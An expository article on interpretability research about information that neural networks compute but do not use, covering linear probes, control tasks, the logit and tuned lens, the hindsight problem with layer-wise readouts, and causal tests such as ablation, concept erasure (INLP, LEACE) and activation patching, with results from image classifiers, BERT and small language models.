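# Information that neural networks compute but do not use

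## What it means for a network to ignore its own results

Trained neural networks often compute information that would improve their answers but do not use it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained an image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures that nearly always showed waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. The classifier was right about 75% of the time on the group of test pictures it handled worst, which showed a bird against the wrong background. When the researchers fitted a new final layer to the numbers that the same network already computed, accuracy on the worst group rose to about 93%.

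The original network therefore had most of what it needed to name the bird one step before the output, but its answer was too often based on the background. "Ignore" here means that the connections from the useful numbers to the output are missing or too weak to determine the answer. This failure is easy to confuse with the more ordinary one in which the network never computed the answer, and distinguishing the two requires some terminology.

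### Layers, activations and the readout

A neural network is a chain of layers. The first layer takes the input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or a code for each word. It multiplies these by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sums. The resulting list is the input to the next layer. The list that a layer produces for a given input is its activation, also called a hidden state or a representation. The last activation in the bird classifier has 2,048 numbers. A language model produces a separate activation at each position in the text, and some layers move information between positions.

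The readout is the last step, which turns the final activation into a score for each possible answer. These raw scores are the logits. For answer *k* the logit is

z_k = w_k · h + b_k

where *h* is the final activation, *w_k* is the list of weights for that answer and *b_k* is a constant. The answer with the largest logit wins. To get probabilities, the network exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. A readout of this kind can only weigh and add, so information that *h* holds in some more tangled form is out of its reach, and a number with zero weight has no effect on the answer.

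### Why useful information may get no path to the output

The training objective is the quantity that training minimises or maximises. For classifiers and language models it is usually the cross-entropy loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, averaged over the training data. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and moves every weight in the direction that lowers it. For the readout weight that connects the number *h_j* to the logit of answer *k*, the slope of the loss on one training example is

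(p_k − y_k) · h_j

where *p_k* is the probability the network gave to answer *k*, and *y_k* is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

The push on the weight is thus the remaining error times the activation. If *h_j* has no relation to the remaining errors across the training data, the pushes cancel. Weight decay, a common addition to the objective that penalises large weights, then shrinks the connection. If the errors are close to zero, there is hardly any push, however informative *h_j* may be. An example whose correct answer already has probability 0.99 pushes one fiftieth as hard as an example at 0.5. The same limits apply to weights in earlier layers, because their corrections come through the connections that follow them. The formula includes only the training data and the training task, so a feature's usefulness for other inputs or tasks does not strengthen its connection.

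*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with two classes of points in a plane and a network of 500 hidden units. When no straight line can separate the classes, the network learns a curved boundary that depends on both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opens a narrow gap between the classes, and the network then separates them by the horizontal coordinate alone. Longer training, other optimisers and other architectures did not restore the curved boundary. The paper also proves, for a simplified linear model with two coupled features of unequal strength, that strengthening the stronger feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes a network that separated cats from dogs by light intensity and did not learn the animals' whiskers or shape,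 though the pictures contained both.

Starvation in this full form means that the network never learns the neglected feature. The bird classifier is a milder case, in which the feature exists but the readout gives it too little weight. It was there partly because the network had learned it before being trained on birds. Kirichenko and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A new last layer trained on that network's features reached 88.7% accuracy on the worst group, even when the rest of the network had not been trained on birds. Training on a narrow objective can preserve features that it did not produce and that the objective barely requires.

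### Present, decodable, used

An activation *h* contains information about a property *Z* if knowing *h* reduces uncertainty about *Z*. The amount of information is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Saying that a layer contains information about a property is a weak claim, because the input already contains that information. Each layer computes its activation from the one before, so if the input is a picture of a bird, no layer can hold more information about the bird than the pixels do.

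Researchers call information in a network decodable if a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations, can predict it. A successful probe shows that the information is in a form that a simple reader, such as the probe, can pick up. The result depends on the choice of reader. As *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) puts it, "Decodability is a property of a reader".

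A network uses information if removing or changing that information alters the network's output. Being able to decode information from a network or a brain does not show that it is used. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people sorted the objects.

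*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns these distinctions into tests, using three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science. An activation pattern represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the network uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern can misrepresent the property on a particular input. Harding tests the first criterion by training a probe and checking that its loss is low on examples it has not seen. The probe's expected loss is an upper bound on H(Z | h), the entropy of the property given the activation pattern, so a low loss guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information between the two.

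To test whether a network uses its information about *Z*, an experimenter changes an activation while the network is running, so that probes for *Z* become less certain but probes for other properties still predict what they did before. If the output gets worse, the network was using the information. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers read an activation, so Harding requires the change to reduce the certainty of every successful probe for *Z* that could plausibly model those layers. If the rest of the network is linear, the probes should be linear too. No experiment can check every such probe, and Harding accepts that real tests will be approximate and that representation comes in degrees.

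Harding imagines a language model, fine-tuned to judge grammar, that rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suspects that the model treats "waltzes" as a verb, so they shift the activation until probes classify the word as a noun, changing nothing else. If the model now finds the sentence more acceptable, the activation had misrepresented the word. But if the model rejects the sentence even though the probes already classify "waltzes" as a noun, the intervention has nothing to correct. The error then arises somewhere after the activation, and the network has ignored its own result.

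Whether a network uses information also depends on the context, so a claim that information is unused has to specify the context. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation deployable for a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context, and inert with respect to that context if it does not. A representation is flexibly deployable if it also works in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it. In their experiments, models encoded the layout of a grid from a random walk and could continue the walk immediately, but struggled when they had to use the same information slightly later in the prompt.

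### Scores that move and decisions that do not

Information can affect a network's output scores (logits) without ever changing its answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a small example. The correct label *Z* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the final activation equals *Z*. The readout gives answer 0 a logit of 0 and answer 1 a logit of *Z* − 2, so the logits are (0, −2) when the label is 0 and (0, −1) when it is 1. Answer 0 has the higher logit in both cases, so the network always chooses it and is right half the time, even though the second logit identifies the label without error.

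The probability of answer 1 does move, from about 12% to about 27%. If we remove the information by fixing the second logit at its average, −1.5, accuracy stays at one half, but the average cross-entropy rises from 0.72 to 0.95. Whether this network "uses" the label therefore depends on whether we score its decisions or its probabilities, and Harding's test applies whatever measure of success comes with the task.

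A probe on the final activation would be correct on every one of this network's errors, but that wouldn't prove that the readout threw the information away, because the logits still contain all of it. Real models are less clear-cut. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model with saved checkpoints from its training, texts that paired six names with six items, then asked for the item belonging to one name. Among the wrong answers, the median gap between the winning logit and the correct one was 2.9 early in training and 1.6 at the end. The correct item ranked second in 12 of 232 early errors and 43 of 193 late ones. These are different sets of errors, so the comparison is rough, but when the model was wrong, the correct item seems to have come closer to winning later in training.

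### How a good intermediate result fails to decide the answer

In the simplest case, the information is inert, meaning that a probe can decode it but it has no causal effect on the output in the task at hand. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of nested brackets. Probes recover the depth of nesting and a distance variable, even on inputs unlike the training data. Ablating (removing) the parts of the activation that these probes read while the network runs has almost no effect on its behaviour. This need not be a defect, because to choose the right closing bracket, a network needs the type of the last bracket still open but not the number of open brackets.

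In other cases, unused information accompanies poor performance. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tests language models on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose visible symbols depend on an unseen, changing state. In OLMo-2-1B, a small open model that does the task badly, a probe accurately recovers the ideal estimate of the unseen state from the model's activations. Interventions on that estimate failed completely, even activation patching, which replaced the whole activation with one from another input, layer or run.

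If an intervention on some information doesn't change a network's output, the network may be ignoring that information, or the intervention may be broken. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* reports a steering experiment with this ambiguity. In a check planned beforehand, the researchers pushed the activation at the answer position towards a different answer, but none of the 400 answers changed. They correctly declared the experiment uninterpretable and drew no conclusion about whether the network used the information.

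Information can also affect the logits but be outweighed by a stronger, conflicting influence. In the bird classifier, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the logits for the bird alone and the background alone added up to roughly the logits for the full picture. Suppose a waterbird adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" and a forest behind it subtracts 3. The network then classifies the picture as a landbird, even though the bird has had its full effect on the score. The remedy is to change the readout weights. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) notes that retraining only the last layer leaves the misleading feature as decodable as before but changes how much it contributes to the prediction.

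To affect the answer, information that forms at one position in a network must also reach the position the readout uses, and only the remaining layers can carry it there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects in images. These models divide an image into patches and keep an activation for each. In the final layer, probes recover the count accurately from the patches that contain objects, but patching those activations no longer affects the answer. In the middle layers, patching the activations for the object patches flips the answer, though probes find little information about the count there. The middle-layer result shows why Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance from causal role. The experiment shows that the object patches affect the answer, but not what they contribute to it.

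Finally, the scores may be good but the cut-off between answers badly set. This is the only fault of the network in Ravulapalli and Chadha's miniature case. Adding 1.5 to its second logit for every input changes the two pairs of scores to (0, −0.5) and (0, 0.5), which makes every answer correct. In general, no constant will do that for a classifier that gives more weight to the background than to the bird, because the background raises the score on some pictures and lowers it on others. Kirichenko and colleagues mention earlier work by Menon and colleagues that tried threshold correction alongside retraining the classifier.

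### Computed results and residues of the input

All of this assumes that the network has computed a result it could ignore. A successful probe does not by itself show this, because activations retain much of the input, and the probe may do the rest of the computation itself. If a probe can tell from the first layer whether a picture contains much blue, the network has done little more than pass on the pixels.

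*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a recurrent network, one that updates its internal state over many steps, on Sudoku, mazes and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Probes could decode many task variables from its states. But features that derive directly from the input were decodable from the earliest states on, and ablating the directions the probes found did about as much damage as ablating random ones. A reader who saw only the probe accuracies could easily have concluded that the network was working out intermediate results.

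One safeguard is to run the same probe on something that cannot contain the result, such as an early layer or a network trained on a different task, and compare the accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with composite images that had an easy digit in the top half and a harder digit in the bottom half. They trained one network to recognise only the easy digit, then fitted a new last layer to identify the harder one, which it did with 92.5% accuracy. The same method gave 99% for a network trained on composites in which both digits always agreed with the label, even though that network's own answers always followed the easy digit when the halves disagreed. Training on the harder digit therefore accounts for only the last six or seven points of the 99%.

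## Reading information out with probes

Researchers train a probe after the network's own training has finished. The most common kind, the linear probe, has the same form as a classifier's readout, but researchers supply the labels, so they can use it to look for properties that the network was never trained to predict.

### How to train a linear probe

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) looks for parts of speech in ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. The labels come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences in which each word has one of 45 grammatical tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

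The researcher first freezes the network, so that its weights can no longer change. Each labelled sentence then goes through it, and the researcher stores the activation *h* that one chosen layer produces for each word, together with the word's tag. These pairs are the training data for the probe, which computes

p = softmax(A h + b)

where *A* has one row of weights for each tag, *b* has one constant for each tag, and softmax is the name for the step that turns scores into probabilities. Gradient descent adjusts *A* and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy loss. This is ordinary logistic regression with the activation as its input. Finally, the researcher measures accuracy on sentences that the probe has not seen. On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe named the right tag for 97.2% of words.

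### Why presence is cheap

It would be natural to conclude that ELMo's first layer has worked out the parts of speech. But the tags depend on the sentence, and the sentence was the input. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, holds that for any function *t* of an input *X*, and any label *Y*,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

A layer cannot hold more information about a task than the input does, and in practice it may not lose any either. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that there are only countably many sentences, whereas activations are lists of real numbers, so every sentence can have its own activation. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) concludes that the activations of BERT, a widely used transformer language model, contain exactly the same information about any task as the original sentence.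 A probe with unlimited computing power would therefore do equally well with any layer or with the raw text.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, avoid this result by measuring information relative to a limited reader. Let *V* be the set of predictors that the reader may use, for instance all linear probes. The reader's remaining uncertainty, H_V(Y | X), is the lowest average value of −log f[x](y) that any predictor *f* in *V* achieves, where f[x](y) is the probability it gives to the correct label. The V-information is

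I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

where ∅ means that the reader sees no input and can only go by how common each label is. If *V* contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller *V*, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has as much mutual information with any label as the plain text but is almost worthless to a reader who cannot break the cipher.

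Suppose the input is two random bits and the question is whether they differ. The input determines the answer, so the mutual information is one bit. But the linear probe with the lowest average log loss on the two bits gives each answer a probability of one half, so the V-information for linear probes is zero. If a layer compares the bits and stores the result as a number, the V-information for linear probes rises to one bit at that layer. A probe's loss on unseen data is a direct estimate of H_V(Y | h), but it gives only an upper bound on the ordinary entropy H(Y | h).

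Probing therefore makes sense as a search for information that has become easy to read. *Conditional probing* (2021) uses the same theorem to reach this view, and extends V-information to several inputs at once so that researchers can measure how much readable information an activation adds to a baseline. The baseline might be the network's input layer or, when the probe predicts whether a language model's answer is right, the text and logits of that answer.

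### Controls

Even a linear probe can reach high accuracy on part-of-speech tagging by recognising each word and memorising its usual tag, because most English words nearly always have the same one. To see how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang built control tasks. They assigned each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "the" might always count as a past-tense verb. Grammar doesn't help with these tasks, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

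The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe's extra tenth of a point on the real tags is poor evidence about what ELMo encodes, because that probe could learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the usual way to restrain a probe, did not improve selectivity.

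Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer, slightly lower than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points. Individual words were harder to recognise from the second layer, so the probe must have relied more on something other than word identity.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its method prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% on a control task with random labels, although the paper's other tests had indicated that it learned very little by itself. The paper seems right on this point. A layer that preserves word identity helps the probe succeed on a control task, so selectivity measures the probe and the layer together.

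A probe's control has to test for the shortcut that the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control in AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

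Another control replaces the trained network with an untrained one. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors but passed them through recurrent layers with random weights. The linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy, with a selectivity of 20.6 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That may be true even here, but the random layers had learned nothing, so whatever they encoded must have come from the word vectors.

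*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) randomises all of BERT's weights. A simple probe on the network's activations for 300 film-review sentences still predicted better than chance whether the review was favourable. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people.) Random layers scramble the words without erasing them, and untrained image networks similarly pass on visual features. A probe's score on a trained network should therefore be compared with its score on a random network as well as with chance. The paper also suggests randomising single blocks of layers, or using checkpoints from partway through training, to find out where information becomes readable.

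Researchers can also train a probe on some words or structures and test it on others. If the test sentences mark past tense with different verbs from the training sentences, the probe can't rely on a memorised list of verbs and must use something the verbs have in common. A probe can pass this test even if the network doesn't use the information, as happened with nesting depth in the bracket-sequence transformers.

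### Decoding a property that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether decodable information must be useful to the network. They trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard set of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense does not vary in this subset, it cannot help to distinguish the three answers. They built similar subsets with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and only singular objects (43,178 pairs). For comparison, they trained the same networks on unrestricted samples of equal size.

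They used four sentence encoders, one that added up word vectors and three recurrent ones that condensed their states in different ways. They then tested whether a probe with one hidden layer of 200 units could recover the property from the finished sentence vectors, using separate sentences with held-out words. The table gives the probe's accuracy for the recurrent encoder that averages its states, compared with 50% for guessing.

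| Property | Pretrained word vectors, unrestricted data | Pretrained word vectors, property held constant | Random word vectors, unrestricted data | Random word vectors, property held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Holding the property constant barely changed probe accuracy. With pretrained word vectors, accuracy fell by at most 2.6 points across the twelve combinations of four encoders and three properties, and in two of them it rose slightly. Probes could recover tense almost as well from networks trained without any variation in tense, so recovering it from a network trained on unrestricted data does not show that the network learned tense in order to judge inference.

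Most of the decodable information came from elsewhere, partly from pretrained word vectors. The encoders in the two left-hand columns started with vectors trained on a large body of text. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell by about 10 to 20 points but stayed above chance, and whether the property varied in training again made little difference.

The automatic procedure for identifying tense agreed with the probing benchmark's own labels only 89% of the time, so the subsets probably included some present-tense sentences by mistake. In a second experiment, which did not depend on such labels, Ravichander and colleagues trained a recurrent network on an artificial task with strings of the letters *a* and *b*. The second string "follows" from the first if both begin with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings. The *c* had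 no relation to the answer, and the network learned the task perfectly. A separate classifier could still tell from the network's activations, with about 90% accuracy, whether a string contained a *c*.

A likely reason is that a recurrent network updates its state at every letter, and the training objective does not reward removing the trace. Smaller encoders kept less of the trace and did the task equally well, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the reason.

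Ravichander and colleagues also tried to remove the trace of the *c* by training the network to make a second classifier fail to detect it. At one setting, that classifier's accuracy fell to 49%, no better than guessing, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same activations was 94.5% accurate. So the failure of one probe does not prove that the information is gone.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

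Unlike probes, the logit lens does not need labels chosen by the researcher. This method, which nostalgebraist introduced in the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, applies a language model's own output layer to the activations at an intermediate layer to show which word the model would predict if it stopped there.

This is possible because each layer of a transformer adds its result to the activation it receives. If *F* is the layer's contribution, then

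h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

and the final activation equals an intermediate one plus everything the remaining layers add. The logit lens sets those additions to zero:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm[h_ℓ] W_U

where *LayerNorm* rescales the activation to a standard range and *W_U* is the readout matrix, which gives every word or word fragment in the vocabulary a logit. In the largest version of GPT-2, it turns 1,600 numbers into 50,257 logits. The predictions in the early layers of GPT-2 were often nonsense or crude guesses, and they approached the final prediction gradually, in many cases long before the last layer. The post warns that the activations probably also contain information that does not show up as a prediction of the next word.

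The logit lens assumes that every layer's output is in the format that the readout uses. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this assumption often fails. In the language models BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the current input word. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some words over others until the very end of the network.

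Their tuned lens first translates the activation into the format of the last layer:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Each layer has its own matrix *A_ℓ* and constants *b_ℓ*, and the readout is unchanged. Training adjusts them to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the full model's final probabilities for the same text, even when the model is wrong. So if the tuned lens gives the right answer at an earlier layer and the full model gives a wrong one, the lens did not learn that answer from a researcher's labels, as an ordinary probe could have.

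Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens depends on the same parts of an activation as the model. At one layer of Pythia-410M, they found the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed them from the running model. The effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. This is better evidence than probe accuracy that the model uses what the lens reads, though it concerns next-word prediction in general rather than any particular fact.

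A lens needs no labels, but it reveals a narrower range of information than a probe trained on labels because it can display only what the vocabulary can express as a next word. It would not find the tense of a sentence or the state of a hidden process unless these altered the prediction.

### The hindsight problem

With a probe or lens at every layer, counting a case as solved inside the network if any layer gives the right answer can produce a high count even when the layers contain no information about the answer. For example, if five layers' answers to a yes-or-no question were independent coin tosses, the chance that all five were wrong would be (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32, so at least one would be right in 97% of cases.

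Real layers are not independent, because each one starts from the activation of the layer before it. If all five layers always agreed, at least one would be right 50% of the time, the same as for a single layer. Suppose instead that each layer after the first keeps the previous answer nine times in ten and otherwise tosses the coin again. A wrong answer then stays wrong at each step with probability 0.95, so all five layers are wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.95^4, or about 41%, and at least one is right in the other 59% of cases. If the fifth layer gives the network's answer, about 19% of its errors will follow a correct answer at an earlier layer, even though the network has no information about the correct answers. With independent layers, that share would be 94%.

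Having more possible answers reduces the problem, but by less than the number of answers suggests. Six random guesses among 200 classes include the right one only 3% of the time. But if the network has narrowed the choice to three plausible classes, including the right one, and each of six layers picks among them at random, at least one layer is right 91% of the time.

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, attached six internal classifiers to image networks, at points between 15% and 90% of the way through the computation. For up to about half of a network's errors, at least one internal classifier was right. On a task with 200 classes, the final layer of VGG-16, a standard image network, was 58.6% accurate. Accuracy rose to about 75% when an image counted as correct if any classifier was right. The best single internal classifier on the frozen network scored only 59.3%,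 so almost all of the 16-point gain depends on using the correct label to choose a layer for each image. In the other three frozen networks they tested on this task, no internal classifier matched the final layer.

Some of that gain may be available without knowing the label. Kaya and colleagues report accuracy improvements of up to 8% from stopping at the first internal classifier that is confident enough. Their experiments include both frozen networks and networks trained from scratch together with the internal classifiers, so the figure is not a clean estimate of what an ordinary network discards.

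The same inflation occurs when a researcher tries many layers and reports the best. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately makes this error by testing many combinations of layer and activation pattern in the random BERT for correlation with the reviews' sentiment, and marking every result that would pass the usual 5% threshold on its own. About one unrelated quantity in twenty passes such a test by chance. Researchers can correct for the number of tests, or choose the layer on one set of examples and measure its accuracy on another. For claims about lost answers, they also need to count the cases in which the chosen layer was wrong and the final layer was right.

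## Testing use by removing or replacing information

To test whether a network uses information that a probe can read, researchers can remove the information from the running network, replace it with the corresponding information from another input, or add more of it.

### The interventions

The simplest intervention is to ablate a unit, which is one of the numbers in an activation. Zero ablation sets the unit to 0 for every input. But if its value normally stays near 5, the later layers have never received a 0 there, and the output may get worse for that reason alone. Mean ablation sets the unit to its average over many inputs, so its value stays in the normal range but no longer depends on the input.

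Networks often spread a property over many units. The weights of a linear probe define a direction, a weighted combination of units along which the property varies, and researchers can erase that direction. If *w* is the direction, scaled to length 1, the erased activation is

h′ = h − (w · h) w

For example, let *h* = (3, 1) and *w* = (0.6, 0.8). Then *w* · *h* = 2.6, and the erased activation is (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08). A probe that reads along *w* now gets 0, as it would for any other input after erasure. The effect on the network depends on the readout weights. A logit with weights (0.8, −0.6), which are perpendicular to *w*, is 1.8 before and after erasure, so the information along *w* does not affect that logit. A logit with weights (1, 0) falls from 3 to 1.44.

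Activation patching needs two inputs that call for different answers, which researchers often call the clean and the corrupted input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher runs the model on that sentence and stores the activation of one component. The model then runs on "The Colosseum is in", with the stored activation in place of the new one. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component matters for recalling the city. To patch a single direction from input A into input B, the researcher computes

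h_B′ = h_B + (w · h_A − w · h_B) w

which gives B's activation the value that A has along *w* and leaves the rest alone. Steering is cruder, because it adds the same multiple of *w* to the activation whatever the input.

### Erasing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased six linguistic properties from the last layer of BERT and measured how well the model could still predict words. A single projection rarely erases a property, because a new probe can usually find it along other directions. They therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the property, erases every direction the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what is left. They repeated this until a new classifier scored within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label.

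Any large change to an activation can make the output worse, so the researchers also erased an equal number of random directions for comparison. In another check, they retrained the word predictor with the correct labels of the erased property as extra input. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can explain the loss.

Before any erasure, BERT named the word correctly about 94% of the time, since the word itself was in its input.

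| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions erased | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
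| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

In experiments by Elazar and colleagues, probes identified the starts and ends of phrases far more accurately than guessing, which is right about 59% of the time. Yet erasing this information did not lower the model's accuracy at predicting words. Erasing grammatical relations, the property that probes identified least accurately, eliminated nearly all of that accuracy. Across the properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure.

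Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, and in every case accuracy fell more when INLP erased more directions. BERT's activations have 768 numbers, so erasing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind, as the random control confirms. The gap between the last two columns is therefore better evidence of use than the drop itself. The gap is 44 points for the 45 part-of-speech tags but only 5 for grammatical relations.

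Averages also conceal large differences between words. When BERT had to infer a hidden word from context, as in its training, erasing the twelve tags cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. After the erasure, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "final" instead of "a". Erasing phrase boundaries also had a small effect on hidden words. It lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for starts and 1.5 for ends, compared with less than half a point for erasing random directions. The same information can therefore have no effect when BERT sees the word but help slightly when the word is hidden.

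A property can matter most at a different layer from the one where probes detect it best. For hidden words, erasing the twelve tags did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could detect the tags accurately only towards the last layers.

### Erasing less

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties and found that INLP disturbs much more than the property it targets. In their run, erasing random directions did more damage than erasing grammatical relations or the 45 tags, so the INLP results for those two properties gave no evidence that BERT uses them.

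They compared INLP with two methods that erase fewer directions. Mean projection erases one direction per label, the average activation of words with that label minus the average activation of all other words. LEACE also computes its projection directly from the labels, and its inventors proved that it removes all linear information about the property. The table gives word accuracy after each kind of erasure, with the result of erasing an equal number of random directions in brackets.

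| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech (45 tags) | Part of speech (12 tags) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With mean projection and LEACE, erasing a property always lowered accuracy more than erasing random directions did, which is good evidence that BERT uses all three properties. But grammatical relations matter much less than INLP suggested. Erasing them lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points with the newer methods, compared with 85 with INLP. Supplying the correct labels afterwards brought word accuracy to about 97% with the newer methods but only 87% with INLP, evidently because INLP had also removed information that the labels could not replace.

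The newer methods do not show conclusively how much BERT relies on a property. Probes for grammatical relations scored 14.3% after either mean projection or LEACE, close to the 11.4% from always guessing the most common label, yet mean projection lowered word accuracy by twice as many points as LEACE. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not test phrase boundaries, but the original result for that property is more convincing because INLP probably erased other information too and BERT still lost no word accuracy.

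### Selective units in image classifiers

A unit in an image classifier is selective for a class if it responds more strongly to pictures of that class than to others. The class is easy to decode from selective units. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested whether these units are also the ones the network relies on to classify images. They used four standard networks trained on ImageNet, with 50 classes for AlexNet and eight for VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each class and layer, they sorted the units by selectivity and average activity into a four-by-four grid of equal-sized groups. They trained a probe on each group, then set the group's activity to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes.

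Probes identified a class well from units that responded strongly to it, and also from units that responded more to everything else. Zeroing the second group had no effect on the network's ability to identify the class. Zeroing units that were both highly selective for the class and highly active reduced that ability the most. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, this lowered the rank of the correct answer "bookcase" by nearly 300 places on average. For the junco, a small bird, zeroing any group in any layer lowered its rank by no more than 60 places.

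Zero ablation may account for part of this pattern. A unit that responds to everything except bookcases already has an activation near zero when the picture shows a bookcase, so setting it to zero changes little. Later layers might still depend on that low activation. Testing this would require giving the unit an activation it has on other pictures. The experiment shows that probe accuracy is a poor guide to the damage from zeroing a group of units, but it is weaker evidence about which units the networks use.

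### Patching a network that counts

Patching avoids this difficulty because the patched values come from real inputs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* applies patching to a twelve-layer vision transformer that the researchers fine-tuned on images of black squares and rectangles until it counted up to ten objects without error. In the basic comparison, the clean image contains objects A and B, and the corrupted image contains only A.

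In the early layers, copying the activation of B from the clean run into the corrupted run changes the answer from 1 to 2. In the middle layers, copying the activation of A has the same effect, even though A is in both images, so A's patch must contain information about the rest of the image by that depth. This information is imprecise. When the clean image had four objects and the corrupted image had only a rectangle, copying the rectangle's activation at layers 6 to 8 (counting from 0) raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 4. Copying it at layers 9 to 11 had no effect. Probes on the object patches exceed 90% accuracy only in the final layers.

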